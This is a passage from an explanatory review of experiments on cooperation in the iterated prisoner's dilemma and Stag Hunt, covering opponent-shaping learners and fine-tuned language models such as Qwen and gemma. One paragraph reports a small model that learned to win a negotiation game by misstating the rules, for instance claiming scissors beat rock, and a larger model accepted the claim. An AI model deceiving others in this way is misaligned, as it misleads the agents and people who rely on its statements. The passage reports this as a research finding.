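*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) tested shaping methods on a smaller version of the prisoner's dilemma, played on an eight-by-eight grid with randomly placed coins. A player with one cooperate coin and three defect coins cooperated with probability 25%. The paper's method, Shaper, is a recurrent network that keeps its memory across episodes while its partner learns. The table gives average reward per episode over 100 seeds, with an ordinary PPO learner as the partner in every row.

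| Player's method | Player | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner, trained with its partner | 5.56 | 5.56 |
| Ordinary learner, trained beforehand and then held fixed | 6.33 | 6.96 |
| M-FOS, trained with PPO | 7.42 | 7.28 |
| M-FOS, trained with evolution strategies | 15.49 | 23.88 |
| Shaper, trained with evolution strategies | 22.44 | 21.49 |

Only about 10% of the coins that ordinary learners collected were cooperate coins. With Shaper, the share rose to about 40% for Shaper itself and 60% for its partner. Reward also depends on how often the players interact, so a fourfold increase in reward does not mean cooperation increased fourfold. The two M-FOS rows differ only in optimisation method, which mattered more here than the choice between M-FOS and Shaper.

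Shaper partly succeeded by removing its partner's chances to defect, which is impossible in the matrix game. Early in each series of episodes, it picked up almost all the coins, especially the defect coins. Its partner was left with cooperate coins and learned to use them, so both players gained. In a plain iterated dilemma with payoffs of −1, −3, 0 and −2, Shaper instead exploited its partner almost completely, earning −0.1 per round while the partner earned −2.8.

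Khan and colleagues' scores show that ordinary learners still fail the larger dilemma. They did not test a Stag Hunt, so the scores don't show whether learners fail the dilemma more often than they would fail an equally large Stag Hunt.

### Language models: prompted play

Researchers test language models on these games either by describing the game in a prompt and recording the model's choices, or by training the model with reinforcement learning on the payoffs it earns. Only the second method tests a learning rule, because a prompted model can respond to earlier rounds but its weights stay the same.

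In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) prompted an untrained copy of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to follow strategies like tit-for-tat. The model did so in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but prompting did not produce reliable cooperation in two negotiation games. Piche and colleagues also cite *Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata and colleagues, as part of the evidence that uninstructed models' cooperation is fragile in coordination games.

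A cooperative prompted model may also be easy to exploit. Piche and colleagues trained a small model against a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, in a negotiation game where the players first exchange messages. The small model learned to take more than its share, sometimes by misstating the rules. In one example it held scissors and claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this.

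### Language models: fine-tuning

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison because it fine-tuned the same model on both games. The model, gemma-2-2b-it, has about two billion parameters and was trained with PPO in episodes of 20 rounds. An ordinary learner's prompt contained the payoffs and the previous round's outcome, so the model could reciprocate but could not tell which round was last.

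They also trained a "shaper", which saw counts of all earlier outcomes and updated only after its partner had updated five times. The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

| Game | R, S, T, P | Two ordinary learners | Shaper and ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated dilemma | 3, 0, 4, 1 | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Iterated Stag Hunt | 4, 0, 3, 1 | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |

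Every ordinary pair defected in the dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, nine of ten pairs settled on hare and one on stag, which accounts for the average of 1.30. Ordinary pairs therefore cooperated more often in the Stag Hunt, as usual, but ten runs are far too few to measure the difference.

The shaper led both players to hunt stag in the Stag Hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma it exploited its partner, who ended up with less than mutual defection would have given it. When Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, the shaper taught its partner to cooperate and cooperated itself. In the Stag Hunt, both players already do best when they both hunt stag, so a selfish shaper will cooperate without any change to its payoffs.

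Piche and colleagues found the same drift towards defection in several open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They trained the models with GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares each sampled game with others in a group. In the iterated dilemma, every model's average reward started above the payoff for mutual defection and fell towards it during training.

Their remedy, Advantage Alignment, changes the weight that each action gets in the policy gradient. An action's "advantage", A, is how much better it turned out than the baseline. For player 1's action in round t, the new weight is

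A¹ₜ + βγA²ₜ × (the sum of γᵗ⁻ᵏA¹ₖ over earlier rounds k)

where A¹ and A² are the two players' advantages and β sets the strength of the extra term. If player 1 has recently done well, the sum is positive and the extra term reinforces actions that help player 2. If player 1 has recently done badly, the term reinforces actions that hurt player 2. This pushes the learner towards reciprocity without any calculation of how the partner's parameters will change, which would be very expensive for a language model.

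With this term, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 2.96 per round against itself, close to full cooperation, compared with 1.0 without it. Against an opponent that always defected, the trained model lost the first round and then defected too. However, two of eight seeds still produced greedy models, and training another model, Olmo3 7B, in one of the negotiation games failed in all three runs. Piche and colleagues did not test a Stag Hunt.

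### Why the basin calculations need not carry over

The shares calculated for small policies assume that we draw many starting policies at random. A pretrained model with a given prompt has only one starting policy. Running it with ten seeds changes the sampled actions and the initial values of a few added parameters, but the model starts with essentially the same behaviour each time.

All ten language-model runs of the Stag Hunt began from the same start, so the 90% that ended at hare is not an estimate of the size of hare's basin of attraction. With payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 1, the cooperation threshold is one half, so in a one-shot game half of uniformly drawn starts would lead to stag. If the ten runs had begun from starts drawn this way, the chance of at most one reaching stag would have been about 1%.

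We can still predict the likely direction of learning from a model's starting probabilities. Garcia Segura and colleagues measured how often the untrained gemma model cooperated in the dilemma under different pairs of action labels. The payoffs were the same in every row. The last column, calculated from their figures, estimates the model's reciprocity by averaging over its own last move.

| Labels (cooperate, defect) | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Approximate reciprocity |
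|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, K | 60% | 89% | 89% | 70% | 68% | 0.01 |
| N, Y | 68% | 38% | 87% | 58% | 77% | −0.34 |
| I, X | 12% | 21% | 75% | 34% | 24% | −0.22 |

These are the payoffs of a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus a constant, so cooperating raises a player's total payoff in a long game only if the partner's reciprocity is above 1/3. None of the three starting policies comes close to that. The model often cooperates at first, but it hardly rewards cooperation, and with two of the label pairs it cooperates more after its partner defects than after its partner cooperates. A partner that learns to increase its own payoff would therefore learn to defect. This may also be why Piche and colleagues' models started out cooperative but did not stay that way.

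Other features of language models make the rest of the path harder to predict. A small memory-one policy has a separate number for each outcome, but a language model uses the same weights to respond to every outcome, so learning to defect after one can change its behaviour after the others. Fine-tuning also often includes a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, as in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments. A strong penalty could hold a model near its original cooperation rate even when the payoffs favour defection.

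A model may also cooperate to the end because it never tries anything else. When Garcia Segura and colleagues listed the actions in reverse order, both players cooperated in about 99% of rounds before any training. Some runs stayed there because the players almost never sampled a defection. The researchers had to add an entropy bonus, which they gradually removed, before the shaper learned to exploit its partner. Without the bonus, an experimenter could have mistaken a lack of exploration for a success of the learning rule.

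### When the model recognises the game

A language model has probably been trained on many textbooks and articles that discuss what to do in the prisoner's dilemma. If a prompt names the game or offers the choices "cooperate" and "defect", the model may repeat an answer from that text without using the payoffs. The Stag Hunt is less famous, so recognition could also cause a difference in play between the two games that is unrelated to their incentives.

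Piche and colleagues guarded against this by removing the game's name and calling the actions A and B. But the choice of neutral labels also affects cooperation. In the gemma measurements, changing two letters raised first-round cooperation from 12% to 68%. An experimenter should use several label pairs, swap which label means cooperation, and vary the order in which the prompt lists the actions.

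A model could still recognise the numbers 3, 0, 5 and 1. Multiplying each payoff by 7 and adding 2 gives 23, 2, 37 and 9, which look unfamiliar but leave every equilibrium and cooperation threshold unchanged. A prompted model that reasons from the payoffs should play both versions the same way. In fine-tuning, the experimenter also has to rescale the rewards or the step size to match.

A stronger test keeps the wording and changes the incentives. With payoffs of R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, the best reply to a partner who always cooperates is to defect. Lowering T from 4 to 2 turns the game into a Stag Hunt, where the best reply is to cooperate. If a model told to maximise its own payoff against such a partner gives the same answer in both games, it is not responding to the difference between them.

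Recognising the game matters most in prompted play, where the model's first answer is the result. In fine-tuning, the rewards can override a memorised answer, but learning still starts from that answer. A fair comparison of the two games therefore requires measuring, before training, how often the model cooperates after each possible outcome, and then repeating the training from prompts that produce different starting policies.
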